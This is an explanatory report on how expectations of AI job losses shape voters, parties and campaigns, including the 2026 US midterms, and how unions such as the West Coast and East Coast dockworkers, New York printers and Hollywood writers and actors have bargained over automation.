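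Merely expecting AI to replace workers may also discourage people from taking part in politics. *Perceiving AI as labor-replacing reduces democratic legitimacy and political engagement* (Granulo, Raff and Fuchs, 2026) analysed a survey of 37,079 people in 38 European countries. Most respondents thought AI destroyed more jobs than it created. Those who thought so were less satisfied with democracy and less engaged in the politics of technology, such as debates about how to govern it, even after controls for political views and personal characteristics.

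To test whether expecting AI to replace workers changes political attitudes, Granulo and colleagues ran experiments with 1,202 people in the United Kingdom and 1,200 in the United States. Some read about a future in which AI replaces workers, and others about one in which it creates jobs. The first group reported less trust in democracy and less willingness to get involved in political decisions about AI. AlphaGalileo's *Perceiving AI as a ‘job killer’ negatively influences attitudes toward democracy* stresses that this happened even though AI had not yet affected employment much. People therefore seem to react to expected losses as well as actual ones.

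The experiments compared a gloomy text with a cheerful one, so some of the difference may come from the cheerful text raising people's trust. They also measured responses shortly after reading, and people who felt discouraged then may still vote in the next election. But worried workers might want stricter rules on AI and at the same time do less to get them, which would complicate the idea that worry leads to regulation. Other researchers found something similar when they showed people in the United States, Germany and Italy competing political messages about AI. The messages changed policy preferences in the intended directions but made people less likely to take political action, measured partly by signatures on online petitions.

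### From robots to AI

Industrial robots mostly replaced factory workers without degrees, and men more than women. These groups were already more open to the radical right, and they lived close together in places where a plant closure affected everyone. Graduates are more exposed to AI, but they are generally less likely to support the populist right. Even if worries about AI push them toward it, as happened with factory workers, fewer of them may end up voting for it. Knotz's results show that worries about AI can have this effect, but his respondents hadn't yet used ChatGPT.

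Exposed workers might also expect AI to help them. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that workers in highly exposed jobs tend to expect higher productivity and better pay. If they believe these gains will outweigh the risk of replacement, exposure should weaken their support for redistribution and for the parties that advocate it. That would move them to the right, probably towards pro-business parties, but for a different reason from the factory workers. They would also have little reason to want limits on AI.

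The most direct American evidence so far links AI adoption to Democratic gains. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) studied the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections, using millions of job advertisements to measure the ratio of AI-related vacancies to unemployed workers in each county. Where this ratio was one standard deviation higher, the Democratic vote share rose by 3.4 percentage points more. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds.

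Antoniades and colleagues measure jobs that AI created, so their study can't show how people vote when AI replaces them. They argue that moderate voters rewarded the Democratic president for a strong local economy, and that AI jobs attracted educated people who already leaned left. Only the first of these effects involves people changing their vote.

The effect also looks too large. A one-standard-deviation increase in the share of AI vacancies is only about 0.1%, yet its estimated effect is more than three times that of a one-standard-deviation rise in robot exposure on the vote for Trump (1.3 × 0.8, or about 1 point). Counties with many AI vacancies were probably doing well in other ways too. Antoniades and colleagues control for robots, imports, Covid-19 and local economic conditions, but it is hard to control for everything that attracts technology firms to a county.

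Their two explanations predict different results in the 2028 presidential election. If moderates reward whichever party holds the White House, places where AI creates jobs should swing towards the Republicans. If AI jobs mainly attract left-leaning graduates, the same places should keep becoming more Democratic.

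## How parties and campaigns respond

Workers can vote for limits on automation, or for better benefits, only if a party offers them. Even politicians who know that workers are worried may offer something else, or avoid the subject because they don't expect it to win votes.

### What politicians propose

Chueri and Törnberg collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A multilingual search for words related to AI and automation found 19,411 candidates. The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to pick out the 5,317 speeches that connected AI with work. The model also labelled each speech by whether it described AI as a threat or an opportunity, and by which of the four families of policy it proposed. A speech could have two labels of each kind, so one that called for both training and restriction counted towards both. The researchers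 did not give the model information about what kind of party the speaker belonged to or whether that party was in government.

A human coder read 538 of the speeches to check these labels. The model and the coder agreed 97.8% of the time on whether a speech was about AI and work. The model scored 0.88 out of 1 for its policy labels, on a measure that penalises both missed and mistaken labels. It scored 0.83 on 190 speeches chosen to be difficult.

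Enablement made up 55.2% of the policy responses, restriction 21.8%, training 20.6% and compensation 2.3%. Mistakes by the model can't explain differences this large, since even if it had missed half of the proposals for compensation, the true share would be below 5%. Only about 125 mentions of compensation appeared in more than three years, roughly two-thirds about income support and the rest about shorter working hours.

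Busemeyer and Tober found that workers who feel at risk tend to put compensation first, so politicians seem to be offering something quite different. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because the search would miss a speech in which a politician argues for higher unemployment benefits without mentioning AI.

The figure for restriction, on the other hand, overstates how often politicians proposed to protect jobs. Chueri and Törnberg grouped the restriction proposals by topic and found that 36% were about copyright and protecting the media and creative industries. Only 27% were about safeguards against job losses, which is about 6% of all policy responses (0.27 × 21.8%). Another 13% were about software that manages workers and similar issues. The researchers treat this breakdown as exploratory, so these figures are rough.

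Party families differed little in how often they talked about AI and work, but a good deal in what they said about it.

| Party family | AI's effect on work | Most common response |
|---|---|---|
| Radical left | A threat in about nine in ten speeches | Restriction |
| Greens | More often a threat | Restriction and enablement about equally |
| Social democrats | A threat and an opportunity about equally often | Enablement |
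| Liberals, Christian democrats, conservatives and radical right | An opportunity in 80–86% of speeches | Enablement |

The percentages cover speeches that clearly described AI as a threat, an opportunity or both. Speakers who described a threat mostly proposed restricting AI, and those who described an opportunity overwhelmingly proposed enabling it. The parties' disagreement about policy therefore seems to begin with a disagreement about how AI will affect work.

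Radical-right politicians talk about AI much as conservatives do, even though people more exposed to robots have been more likely to vote for the radical right. Some of these voters may have wanted protection from automation. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that radical-right politicians find it easier to talk about national strength and the danger of falling behind than about workplace regulation.

Politicians from governing parties were somewhat more likely than opposition politicians to describe AI as an opportunity and favour enablement. Opposition politicians more often described it as a threat and favoured restriction. Both groups mentioned training about equally. The comparison accounts for party family, country and year, so the fact that the radical left rarely governs can't explain the difference. But it doesn't show whether taking office changes politicians' views. Governing may make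 them keener on adoption, because they have to attract investment and run public services, or the parties that win power may have been keener to begin with. If governing is the cause, workers who elect a party that promises limits on AI may get fewer limits than it promised.

Parliaments still spend very little time on AI and work. Speeches that matched the search for AI and automation rose from 1.06% of all speeches in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Together, these mean that speeches about AI and work tripled from about 0.19% to 0.57% of all speeches, or about one in 175.

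### Do warnings about jobs win support?

Parties might talk more about AI and jobs if doing so won them supporters. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues tested this in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (2026), with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. In the control group, 66% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, 64% thought politicians should intervene on automation and AI, and 45% were willing to sign one of three petitions on the subject.

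Participants outside the control group first read a three-paragraph statement by an imaginary politician. In the optimistic version, the politician predicted new jobs and promised to promote automation and AI. In the pessimistic version, the politician predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, and promised to protect workers. In the balanced version, the politician called the future uncertain and promised to do both. The table shows each group's difference from the control group in percentage points.

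| Message | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses as a reason | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | No significant change |

Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicising AI makes people less likely to take political action, but their results support this only for the optimistic and balanced messages. A party that wanted to limit automation would presumably use the pessimistic message, which had no detectable effect on willingness to sign. The margin of error was about 2.5 points, so the experiment could have missed a small rise or fall.

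The pessimistic message also raised support for stricter rules on technology companies, or for breaking them up, only slightly, and about as much as the other two messages did. People who read it were more likely than those who read the optimistic message to favour a tax on robots. Otherwise, the pessimistic message mostly increased a general desire for politicians to act, which parties could satisfy by offering training instead of regulation.

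The warning didn't lead to action, perhaps partly because it mostly affected people who had not been worried before. It made optimists much more likely to mention job losses, but had less effect on people who were already pessimistic. It also didn't make people think they were more likely to lose their own job. Gallego's videos of ChatGPT at work did make some viewers feel personally threatened, and a campaign that did the same might have a different effect.

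The petition results have other limitations. All participants had just answered questions about robots, AI and jobs, so even the control group, who read no message, were already thinking about the subject. Only about 3% of participants went on to sign a petition online, and the researchers couldn't match these signatures to the messages people had read.

Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again about two months later and found no remaining differences in policy views. With around 750 people per group, they could easily have missed an effect half as large as the original one. But a campaign would probably have to repeat a message many times for its effect to last until election day.

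A candidate who promises to protect workers also seems to gain less when the threat is technology. In an experiment by Borwein and co-authors (2024), cited by Battiston and colleagues, people in ten countries read excerpts from speeches by candidates who promised to protect workers from offshoring, from automation and AI, or from changes in what consumers buy. Some speeches also used populist rhetoric, with or without ethno-nationalist rhetoric. Support for protecting workers was lower when the threat was technology than when it was something else.

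People may prefer protection from offshoring to protection from automation because they can blame offshoring on foreigners, but that can't fully explain the preference, since changes in consumer demand can't be blamed on foreigners either. Promises to prevent automation may also be less attractive because voters think it brings worthwhile benefits or that governments can't stop it.

Telling workers that technology threatens their own jobs doesn't seem to change which issues they want candidates to prioritise. *Technology Threats to Employment, Issues, and Candidate and Party Preferences* (2022) describes American experiments in which researchers gave randomly chosen people this information and asked them about imaginary candidates with different priorities. The information made Republicans, and independents whose jobs were less exposed, slightly more supportive of Republican candidates. These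 results give neither party much reason to talk about automation.

### Why parties are cautious

Parties don't yet know who will lose from AI. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that too few people may have clearly lost out so far to form a political constituency, and Battiston and colleagues add that parties find it hard to choose whom to appeal to. A party using exposure scores from 2017 would have campaigned among telemarketers and data entry clerks, whereas one using newer scores would have campaigned among writers and financial analysts.

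But uncertainty about who will lose their job could also make automation a more attractive issue for parties. If almost anyone might lose their job, almost everyone has a reason to want insurance, and a party could promise better benefits without knowing who will need them. Parties rarely make that promise, which suggests that uncertainty only partly explains why they rarely campaign on automation.

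It is also unclear which party voters trust on AI. Parties prefer to campaign on issues where voters already think they are competent, and many voters think this of the left on public services. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in September 2026 gave Republicans a small lead over Democrats on handling AI. A Democrat who saw that poll might have worried that talking about AI would help Republicans.

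Politicians may also fear driving away investment. In the parliamentary speeches, competitiveness and innovation made up 38% of what speakers said about AI's opportunities, and falling behind in the AI economy made up 15% of what they said about its threats. A minister who thinks strict rules will send laboratories and data centres abroad has a reason to avoid such rules even if most voters want them.

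Chaudoin and Mangini argue that a populist who attacks robots divides American nationalist voters, because limits on automation can hurt American technology firms, while one who attacks offshoring keeps them together. Their argument doesn't explain why radical-right parties generally favour adoption even in countries that import most of their AI.

### AI and jobs in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 provide a partial test of these explanations, because candidates campaigned on AI far more than in earlier elections. Some talked about jobs directly. Abdul El-Sayed, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Michigan, called AI the most important issue of the election and linked it to jobs and the cost of living (Curi, 2026, *Three questions that will define AI's political power*). He proposed a new federal agency to regulate AI and a ban on superintelligence. Tomorrow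 Together, a Democratic group, ran a $4 million campaign attacking Republicans' record on AI in four swing districts. *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz* (Curi, 2026) describes the campaign as a test of voters' anxiety about AI.

Campaigns spent $173 million during the general election on advertisements about data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, according to figures from AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026, *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war*). Democrats spent $140 million, Republicans $28 million and independents $5 million. More than half of the money went to Ohio, Michigan, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania. AdImpact found no advertisement that made an openly positive case for data centres.

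Each party had spent a little over $20 million between January and August, according to NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). They made much the same argument, that data centres get too many tax breaks and push up electricity bills. The later figures may cover more races, but Democrats clearly decided to spend much more on the issue as the election approached.

The number of advertisements that mentioned jobs is harder to establish. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races for Congress and governor in which campaigns attacked technology companies or promised to hold them to account. Democrats did so more than four times as often as Republicans, and the most common themes were the cost of living and corruption. But Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, searched for phrases such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids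 online", and not for "jobs", "automation" or "AI". It could easily have missed an advertisement about software replacing office workers.

Curi notes that the AI industry's two largest political networks hardly mentioned AI in their television and online advertisements. The networks are Leading the Future, whose backers include OpenAI's president, and Public First, which favours tighter regulation and whose donors include Anthropic's chief executive. Both spend through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they act independently of candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, found that they spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Alex Bores, a candidate in New York. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

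Groups that favour rapid AI development had also supported candidates in both parties, spending $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, according to *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026).

#### How the explanations hold up

The focus on data centres fits the idea that parties need to know who is losing. People who live near a data centre or pay higher electricity bills know they are affected, and a candidate can speak to them in one town and promise to stop one building. Nobody can yet identify or locate the workers whom AI will replace in the same way, and many of those affected so far are young people whom employers never hired.

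Fear of losing investment seems to have held politicians back only until voters became angry enough. Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, said in 2025 that his state was "all in on AI", but called for new guardrails in 2026. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, which has more planned data centres than any other state, called for restrictions shortly before the election. Their calls show that the tendency of governing parties to favour adoption is not fixed. Many Republicans, including President Trump, still argued that data centres would bring jobs and that the United States had to stay ahead of China.

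Democrats also campaigned without clear ownership of the issue. They were slightly behind on AI in the September poll but later spent five times as much as Republicans on data-centre advertisements. They may have avoided the problem by presenting data centres as an issue of household bills and corruption, which candidates know how to campaign on, instead of asking voters to trust them on a new technology.

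People can also support restrictions on AI for reasons other than job worries. A ban on new data centres, like the one Bernie Sanders proposed after warning of mass job losses, would appeal to someone who wants cheaper electricity as much as to someone who fears being replaced. Electricity bills are easier to campaign on than future job losses because voters already receive them.

### What research after the election found

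Democrats won control of Congress, and super PACs that favoured the AI industry struggled to turn spending into victories (Chow 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). But AI may have had little effect on most people's votes. In a survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, only 1% said AI drove their vote, the lowest share of any option (Mills 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and three in ten named the state of democracy.

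Questions that ask voters which issue mattered most probably understate worry about AI and jobs. A bookkeeper who voted for a candidate because she feared losing her job to software could reasonably have answered "the economy". These questions also record only each voter's top issue, so an issue that came third for every voter would score zero.

When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents ranked AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. A month before the election, eight in ten Americans had wanted the government to prioritise protecting workers, according to *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026). Many people evidently want action on AI but don't choose a candidate because of it, so politicians have little reason to fear the consequences of doing nothing.

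Voters were much more decisive when they could vote on data centres directly. The side opposed to development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. In a Newsweek webinar that Mills describes, Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, said that Democrats and Republicans had voted similarly in the areas that passed restrictions. In exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), large majorities also opposed building data centres in their own community.

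The exit polls can't show that opposition to data centres changed who won. In Ohio, Democrats spent nearly $28 million on data-centre advertisements and Republicans spent nothing. Sherrod Brown, the Democrat, won a Senate seat with support from people who opposed data centres in their community, according to CBS News (2026). But he also did well among younger voters and people who thought the economy was in bad shape, many of whom would probably have supported a Democrat anyway. A late change of position didn't guarantee success either, since Shapiro won and Abbott lost.

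Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in several states, did hear a good deal about jobs. Mills reports that in the same webinar, Mamo said young union members in Michigan feared what AI would do to the careers they were just starting, and that some worried about going into debt to learn skills that AI would make useless. Other voters felt that the world was changing faster than they could control, but were not angry about anything specific that AI had done.

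These young workers were worried about their futures and presumably wanted a party to offer them something. But when asked what policymakers could do for them, Mamo admitted that there was no robust set of answers yet. He mentioned training and possible rules on layoffs caused by AI, but acknowledged that such rules would be difficult to enforce because it is hard to tell when automation is responsible. The rules also wouldn't help graduates who can't find a first job because employers have stopped hiring.

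## How unions act on the pace of automation

A union can restrict layoffs or new machines through its contract with an employer, without any change in the law. A union that expects machines to take over its members' work can try to ban or delay the machines, exchange its consent for money or job guarantees, or negotiate a say in how the employer uses them. Many contracts combine several of these approaches.

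### How timing affects what a union asks for

Suppose a union could win a ban on automated cranes for the six years of its contract. If the cranes won't be ready for ten years, the ban protects nobody, and the union would do better to ask for higher pay. If the cranes are ready now, the ban suits members who will retire before it ends. But a member 30 years from retirement might prefer a guaranteed job until then, even if the employer could install the cranes immediately in return.

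When members of different ages want different contracts, the larger group may win. If 55 of 100 members are close to retirement, a contract that allows automated cranes and pays large retirement bonuses could pass 55 to 45. People whom the employer would have hired later have no vote. This may be one reason unions often let the workforce shrink by not replacing people who leave.

A union has the most bargaining power over automation when the machines work but the union can still stop the employer from using them. Once the employer can operate without the union's members, a strike loses most of its force.

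No study seems to have measured when union members expected automation and compared those expectations with what their unions bargained for. The evidence comes from contracts, votes and leaders' statements.

### Pressing for higher pay in a declining industry

A union in an industry with little future may simply ask for more money now. Lawrence and Lawrence (1985), in *Manufacturing Wage Dispersion*, call this situation an "end game". In their model, a union weighs higher pay against the jobs it would cost. The percentage of jobs lost when pay rises by 1% is

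job loss = Sβ + V(1 − S)σ

S is labour's share of costs, and β measures how strongly customers react to higher prices. V is the share of output from new plants, and σ measures how easily those plants can use machines instead of workers. Old plants are assumed to need a fixed number of workers.

If S is 0.6 and both β and σ are 1, a 1% pay rise cuts jobs by 1% when all output comes from new plants. When nobody is building new plants, V is zero and the same pay rise cuts jobs by only 0.6%. The union can then demand more, because the owners have already paid for plants that they can't move or easily run with fewer people.

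Lawrence and Lawrence find this pattern in American steel. Hourly wages rose 27% relative to other manufacturing in the 1970s, when demand was stagnant and companies built almost no new capacity, but employment stayed between 549,000 and 627,000. When plants began to close in the early 1980s, higher pay put more jobs at risk, and relative wages fell 12% between 1982 and 1984. A common alternative explanation, which evidence from one industry can't rule out, is that steel companies feared strikes and agreed to a generous contract in 1974 in return for a no-strike pledge.

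The theory doesn't apply directly to automation, because an employer buying labour-saving machines is still investing, and higher pay gives it a reason to buy them sooner. A union should press for pay in this way only if it expects automation to come at about the same time whatever its members earn.

In the present-value model from earlier, suppose members could win an extra $5,000 a year until automation, which would then cost each of them $20,000 a year until retirement. If automation comes in ten years regardless, the raise is worth about $39,000 today to a worker 30 years from retirement. If the raise makes the employer automate after seven years instead, she gets only about $30,000 in extra pay, and the earlier automation costs her another $39,000 in income. A worker five years from retirement gains about $22,000 in both cases. Older members therefore have more reason to accept the raise.

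While a ban on machines lasts, the employer can't respond to higher wages by automating, so a union that wins a ban can also ask for more pay at less risk to its members' jobs.

### Why some unions resist and others don't

In January 2016, dockworkers shut down the port of Rotterdam for 24 hours to protest automation. After more strikes, they accepted automation that July in exchange for job guarantees into 2020. In 2018, the union that represents Las Vegas's bartenders, housekeepers and kitchen staff was also worried about automation, and its members had authorized a strike. The union settled for retraining and advance notice of new technology.

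Parker (2022), in *Adapt or Resist?*, argues that a union's response to automation depends on the mix of occupations it represents. If a union represents one occupation, a machine that does that work threatens nearly every member. If it represents many, most members will keep their jobs and may benefit from a more profitable employer. Leaders of a mixed union also take a risk by resisting. If they fail, the members who wanted to resist may lose their jobs, leaving the leaders with members who never wanted to.

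Parker tests this with two American cases. The first is the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, and its industrial unions, which represented workers in many occupations. Between 1954 and 1969 their leaders welcomed automation, while asking for severance pay, early retirement and retraining for those it would hurt. The second is the New York local of the typographers' union, which resisted new typesetting technology for most of the period from 1948 to 1974. Its members' votes give an unusually clear record of what they wanted:

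| Year | Proposed contract | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | Rules for using automatic typesetting | 317, then 3,798 | 474, then 3,548 |
| 1963 | Limited use of typesetting tape from outside suppliers | 1,557, then 2,562 | 1,621, then 1,763 |
| 1965 | Union veto over new automated equipment | 442 | 28 |
| 1970 | Veto continues | 293 | 8 |
| 1974 | Free automation, with jobs guaranteed for life | 1,009 | 41 |

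Members rejected the 1961 and 1963 contracts before narrowly accepting them. Turnout varied enormously, so the lopsided votes of 1965 and 1970 may partly reflect who took part. But the 1974 result strongly suggests that the printers objected to losing their jobs rather than to the machines.

The printers' resistance harmed others. The Long Island Star-Journal said it would close if it couldn't automate, and it closed when the union struck in 1968. The 1974 contract protected existing printers but left almost no openings for new ones, and the international union disbanded in 1986.

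Parker's comparison has weaknesses. The AFL-CIO's leaders made speeches and lobbied, while the printers' local bargained over specific machines at individual newspapers, and it is easier to welcome automation in general than to accept a particular machine. The two organizations also differed in size and in their members' skills. Parker found no direct evidence that ordinary members of the industrial unions pressed their leaders to accept automation, only that the leaders acted as if members might.

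A union's mix of occupations also can't explain why its position changes over time. The New York printers were as homogeneous in 1974 as in 1965, but by 1974 one newspaper had shown it could publish without them, and the employers were offering jobs for life.

### West Coast dockworkers in 1960

According to Keesling's *An Analysis of the West Coast Longshoring Productivity Trends* (1979), the ILWU, the union of dockworkers on the American West Coast, decided informally in 1957 to let employers buy out the work rules it had won in earlier decades. The union had seen trucks and trains taking coastal cargo from ships and concluded that changes in working methods were inevitable. On Parker's theory, the dockworkers should have resisted, because they mostly did similar work.

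The dockworkers' union and employers signed the Pacific Maritime Association's *Memorandum of Agreement on Mechanization and Modernization* (1960) on 18 October 1960, and it ran until 1 July 1966. It let employers use labour-saving machines and stop hiring people they didn't need. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Industry, 1934-65* (1966) describes the old rules. Eight men had usually worked in the hold at each hatch, four working while four rested, and dockworkers had to move goods from one pallet to another before loading them. The agreement cut the minimum in the hold to four and ended the double handling.

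In return, employers paid $29 million into a fund and promised not to lay anyone off because of automation. *One Union's plan for automation*, a 1964 article in the union newspaper The Western Canadian Lumber Worker, gives the details. A man could retire at 62 on $220 a month until 65, or keep working and collect the same total, $7,920, when he retired. If mechanisation cut average work below 35 hours a week, the fund would make up the difference in pay.

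These terms suited an old workforce, with an average age well over 45. Deaths and retirements removed about 4% of the men each year, so the workforce could shrink by a fifth during the agreement without a layoff. The union and the employers expected that after 1966 machines would reduce the work no faster than men left, so nobody would need the pay guarantee.

Keesling's figures show how this forecast turned out:

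| Year | Hours worked | Tons handled per hour (1960 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 23.8 million | 100 |
| 1966 | 26.7 million | 160 |
| 1970 | 19.7 million | 240 |
| 1977 | 12.0 million | 561 |

The union was roughly right about how much work would disappear but wrong about when. Over the whole period, hours fell by an average of about 4% a year, matching the rate at which men had been leaving. But hours rose during the first agreement, because trade grew even faster than productivity, and then fell by about 7% a year from 1966 to 1977 as containers replaced loose cargo.

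That mistake affected what the union asked for next. By 1966 the fund had $13 million left over, according to FoundSF's *Mechanization on the Waterfront*, and the union paid each of its 10,000 full-time members a $1,200 bonus. The new five-year contract raised the retirement payment to $13,000 but dropped the pay guarantee, just before hours began to fall steeply.

Pacific longshore workers went on strike in July 1971, partly to regain a pay guarantee. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Wage Chronology Pacific Longshore Workers, August 1969-July 1975*, they were out for a total of 134 days, the longest dock strike in American history. The 1972 contract guaranteed 36 hours' pay a week to fully registered men and 18 hours to the less senior "Class B" men. It also imposed a tax of $1 a ton on some containers that other workers had packed or unpacked, but a federal judge ruled it illegal.

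#### Who paid for the 1960 agreement

Employers made the payments, but according to FoundSF, shippers saved about $200 million between 1960 and 1966, nearly seven times the size of the fund.

Much of the burden fell on workers who had no say in the agreement. Under its terms, only men who were fully registered in 1960 could draw on the fund. Weir (1967) writes in *B Men and Automation* that Class B men and casual workers did much of the heaviest work but got none of the money, and that Class B men paid dues but had no vote. He also reports that accidents rose 20% in the agreement's first year, while they fell slightly on the East Coast. Weir was a fierce critic of the union's president, Harry Bridges, and one year's accident figures could be a coincidence.

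Even among full members, 42% voted against the 1966 contract. Weir attributes this opposition to a faster pace of work, which by then affected the older men too.

Dockworkers who kept their jobs did well in the long run. A later contract allowed more labour-saving technology and guaranteed every unionised dockworker a job until retirement, according to the Los Angeles Business Journal's *Shippers Hail Right to Modernize, But Gain Offset by Richer Pensions*. Full-time registered workers earned an average of $243,000 in 2024, according to *Contract Highlights* from the Pacific Maritime Association, the employers' group, but that average leaves out everyone the ports no longer needed to hire.

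### East Coast dockworkers in 2024 and 2025

Dockworkers on the East and Gulf Coasts belong to a different union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA). They had seen automation in California, where driverless vehicles had eliminated hundreds of jobs, according to Fortune (2024). The ILA's existing contract barred semi-automated equipment until both sides agreed on staffing and worker protections.

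The ILA thought semi-automated cranes would eliminate about as many jobs as full automation. Its executive vice-president, Dennis Daggett, wrote in December 2024 that 95% of the work done by the cranes employers wanted was fully automated. He added, "This isn't about safety or productivity—it's about job elimination" (Recycling Today, 2025).

Employers replied in USMX's *Port Modernization and Investment in Technology* (2024) that one terminal had nearly doubled its volume after installing such cranes, and that hours worked had risen by the same proportion. If so, the terminal needed as much labour per container as before. But employers chose the example, and some of the extra containers may have come from other ports, where hours would have fallen.

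Members struck for three days in October 2024 and won a 62% pay rise over six years, which would take the top hourly rate from $39 to $63. The rise depended on an agreement about automation, which the two sides reached in January 2025. Labor Notes' *Longshore Deal Secures New Automation Language and Big Pay Bump* sets out the main terms:

- Employers can't install equipment that works without any human involvement.
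- Employers must add one job for each semi-automated crane, including cranes already in use.
- If the two sides disagree about a new technology, an arbitrator decides.
- Workers again receive payments on every ton of container cargo. These payments date from 1960 and compensate them for the work that containers eliminated, but employers had been keeping half of the money above a certain tonnage.

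Employers also gained broader rights to introduce semi-automated cranes, according to FreightWaves' *ILA, USMX reach contract agreement on automation, avoiding port strike*. The Port of Virginia planned to add 36 to its existing 116. At one job per crane, that would mean 152 jobs, but Labor Notes reckons the port would need more labour without semi-automation. One worker can operate several of the new cranes by video, and the extra jobs in New Jersey will involve maintaining them.

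Members approved the contract by nearly 99%, according to the International Longshoremen's Association (2025). They lose little for now. Employers and their customers bear the cost, and people who would have become crane operators in the 2030s are probably worse off too.

The contract bans full automation only until 30 September 2030. This protects members who retire by then, but younger members will have to win the ban again, after a pay rise that makes each worker a machine could replace 62% more expensive. A union that expected full automation to become practical only after 2030 would have given up little by accepting an end date, but ports elsewhere were already using fully automated cranes.

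The union also had political help. Donald Trump met its leaders in December 2024 and publicly backed them against automation.

### Hollywood writers and actors

In 2023, the unions representing American film and television writers and actors bargained over AI when it had taken very little of their members' work. The writers went on strike in May, five months after ChatGPT's release. They mainly feared that studios would have AI produce a first draft and then pay a writer a lower fee to rewrite it. Actors, who joined them in July, feared that studios would scan their faces and bodies once and reuse the scans without paying them again.

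The agreements they reached that autumn restrict AI-generated writing and digital replicas of actors, as Equitable Growth's *Research shows unions dampen support for right-wing populism and help workers navigate* notes. Under the writers' agreement, AI-generated text doesn't count as a writer's source material, so a studio can't use it to reduce someone's credit or fee. Writers may use AI if the studio consents, but the studio can't require them to, and it must tell them if material it gives them came from AI. Under the actors' agreement, a studio needs an actor's consent to make a digital replica. If it uses the replica in place of the actor during a production, it generally has to pay for the days the actor would have worked.

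These terms make replacing workers with AI less profitable without banning it. If a studio pays an actor the same whether it films the actor or uses a replica, it saves much less by using the replica. The dockworkers' one-job-per-crane rule has a similar effect.

The writers' agreement offers limited protection. It doesn't stop a studio from making fewer programmes or hiring fewer writers who each work faster with AI. It also left open whether studios could train AI on old scripts. Studios and streaming companies paid for the terms, but members went without work for months to get them. The strike also left camera operators, caterers and others who weren't on strike without work for months.

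Both agreements lasted less than three years, with the writers' running until 1 May 2026 and the actors' until 30 June 2026. A short contract makes sense when nobody knows how quickly a technology will improve, because the union can soon ask for stronger terms. But employers may by then have better technology and less need for the union's members, and a union that expects this should want a longer contract.

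### From contracts to laws

A contract binds only the employers who sign it, which puts them at a disadvantage against competitors who don't. The AFL-CIO responded to this problem in the 1950s and 1960s. According to Parker, it first asked individual employers for severance pay and retraining, and later relied more on national laws that would take most of the burden off those employers. Unions now have an even stronger reason to want laws, because their contracts cover only 5.9% of private-sector workers and 10% of all workers in the United States, according to Equitable Growth.

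In October 2025 the AFL-CIO announced a "workers first" agenda on AI that called for training, stronger bargaining rights, and limits on surveillance and automated decisions about staff. Most of these demands concern how employers use AI rather than how soon they adopt it. That fits Parker's theory, since the federation represents people in almost every occupation.

The Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, have sought something closer to a ban by backing state bills that would require a trained human on board self-driving trucks. Like a requirement to hire one worker per crane, such a rule would remove most of the savings from automating the driver's job, but it would also apply to companies without a union. California's legislature, which is controlled by the unions' allies, passed bills of this kind in 2023 and 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In October 2025 he also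 vetoed a union-backed bill that would have required human review before an employer dismissed or disciplined someone based on software's recommendation.

European unions have concentrated on algorithmic management, the use of software to allocate, monitor and evaluate work. An EU directive on platform work, adopted in 2024, requires a human to decide whether to suspend or dismiss someone who works through an app such as Uber. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. The European Trade Union Confederation wants similar rules for all workers, and in December 2025 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on the subject.

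A rule on algorithmic management can help people who expect software to supervise them for many years, but it doesn't stop an employer from replacing staff with software, so it offers little to someone who expects to lose her job that way next year. Equitable Growth describes a similar union complaint about Trade Adjustment Assistance, an American programme for people who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Unions objected that it helped workers after they lost their jobs instead of preventing the losses.

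### Are union members better protected?

Workers seem to see unions as protection, since very bad news about automation made Golin and Rauh's participants more likely to say they would join or stay in one. Some evidence supports this view. Parker cites a study by Haapanala, Marx and Parolin (2022), which found that unions reduce unemployment caused by technology.

Equitable Growth describes a German telecommunications union that got its employer to agree to automate subcontracted work first. This protects the union's members, but the subcontractors' employees may lose their jobs sooner. A study comparing the two groups would find that union members were safer, even if the agreement had saved no jobs overall. A comparison of fully registered West Coast dockworkers with Class B men and casuals would have the same problem.

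In a survey summarised by Equitable Growth, Alexander Hertel-Fernandez found that by 2024 a significant fraction of American union members had contracts with at least one clause on surveillance or management by AI. But these clauses weren't concentrated in the industries where workers reported the most surveillance technology, so they don't always protect the people who need them most. The clauses also vary in how much protection they give, and some only require notice.

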